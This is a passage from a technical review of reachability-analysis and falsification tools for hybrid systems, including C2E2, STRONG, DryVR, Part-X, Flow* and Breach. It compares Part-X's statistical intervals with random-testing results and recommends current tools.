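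It is difficult to find a bound that holds everywhere in the region and isn't too loose. C2E2, a tool from the University of Illinois, originally required users to supply this bound. Fan, Qi and colleagues removed this requirement in *Automatic reachability analysis for nonlinear hybrid models with C2E2* (2016). The tool still needs the equations, and Chen and Sankaranarayanan could not solve any of their 14 problems with it within an hour. The University of Illinois' *C2E2* page lists version 2.1, from summer 2020, as the latest release.

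The Matlab toolbox STRONG computes these margins for linear equations. In *STRONG*, Deng, Rajhans and Julius report that 50 trajectories covered the initial set of a heat-flow model with 60 variables in about a minute. Each margin contains only starting points that lead through the same sequence of modes as the simulated trajectory. The toolbox estimates this coverage from random points, and its "100%" is accurate only to within two percentage points, so a small region could remain uncovered.

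If the equations are not available, a tool has to learn the bound from data. *DryVR 2.0* combines a known graph of mode switches with a simulator that can be a black box. It simulates many trajectories and learns a bound on how fast they separate, using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. With high probability, the learned bound holds for most pairs of trajectories drawn in the same way as the samples. It can still be wrong for a rare pair, so the resulting margins are not a proof like Flow*'s.

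### Statistical guarantees

Part-X, the falsification algorithm that also estimates the share of inputs that violate a requirement, first runs 20 simulations. It fits a Gaussian process to the results, a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untested inputs and the uncertainty of each prediction. Part-X then divides the input space into smaller regions and classifies each one as satisfying the requirement, violating it or undecided. It runs up to 2,000 simulations in total, and most of those after the first 20 test inputs in undecided regions. The method assumes that robustness is locally continuous, so small changes in the input usually cause only small changes in robustness.

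Random testing provides a check on the intervals that Part-X reports. If 1% of inputs violate a requirement, random testing takes 100 simulations on average to find a violation. The table compares the intervals with random testing results for requirements on the car with an automatic transmission, with prescribed inputs. Khandait and colleagues reused the Part-X figures from 2025.

| Requirement | Random simulations per violation | Implied share of violating inputs | Part-X, 95% interval |
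|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, car speed below 120 | none in 15,000 | below 0.02% | 0 to 0.06% |
| AT2, engine speed below 4,750 rpm | 18.8 | 5.3% | 11.6% to 27.7% |
| AT52, at least 2.5 s in second gear | 74.1 | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
| AT54, at least 2.5 s in fourth gear | 47.9 | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT6a, car speed below 35 for 4 s at low engine speed | 156.6 | 0.6% | 5.8% to 19.4% |
| AT6b, car speed below 50 for 8 s at low engine speed | 472.2 | 0.2% | 3.4% to 19.7% |

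Only the intervals for AT1 and AT54 agree with random testing. The implied shares are rough because most come from ten violations, but chance cannot explain a ninefold gap like the one on AT6a. The two methods may have drawn their inputs somewhat differently, although the prescribed format makes a large difference unlikely. The Gaussian process is a more likely cause, because gear changes can make robustness jump and the intervals depend on the accuracy of the model's predictions.

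For the F-16, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero, although four other methods found a crash in every trial. The organisers' checking program does not support this model, so they have not confirmed the crashes. Part-X is still a good search method, as it found a violation of AT1 in all ten trials, after 30.5 simulations on average. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse Part-X's intervals in depth.

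Conformal prediction, another statistical method, needs no assumption about the shape of the robustness function. Suppose an engineer wants to know how far off Breach's predictions are when it extrapolates from the trajectory that starts at 0.25. The engineer draws 99 random starting values between 0 and 0.5, simulates each one, and sorts the prediction errors by size. There is then at least a 95% probability that the error on the next random run will be no larger than the 95th smallest error, which would typically be about 0.006.

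This guarantee requires only that the new run come from the same distribution as the 99 earlier ones, but it allows one run in 20 to fall outside the margin. Widening the estimate by 0.006 raises its upper end from 0.625 to 0.631, which is still below the true value of 0.632. The guarantee also fails if an adversary or a search algorithm chooses the starting value.

### Flow* and Breach today

Flow* took part in the non-linear competition in 2020. *ARCH-COMP21 Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, 2021) lists five tools for 2021, and Flow* was not among them, nor was it among the entrants in 2026. Version 2.1.0 of Flow*, from March 2017, was still the latest release more than two years later.

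Other programs still use Flow* as a library. Zhong and Jia tell users of *CROWN-Reach* to download the Flow* source code and compile it during installation. CROWN-Reach's 2026 results passed Holzinger and Ladner's repeatability check, so the code still works, at least in the competition's packaged environment. *Flowstar.jl* lets users run Flow* from the programming language Julia, though only for systems without jumps.

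Breach is also a component of other tools, such as ForeSee and FlexiFal. Verimag's page gives no version number or release date and refers users to GitHub.

An engineer who wants to enclose a reachable set today should probably try CORA or JuliaReach first. Both took part in the non-linear competition in 2025 and 2026, and JuliaReach's developers revised its Taylor-model libraries between the two competitions. Breach is still a reasonable choice for checking STL requirements on a Simulink model, but for a difficult search, ForeSee has the same interface and a better way to handle requirements that involve several signals.
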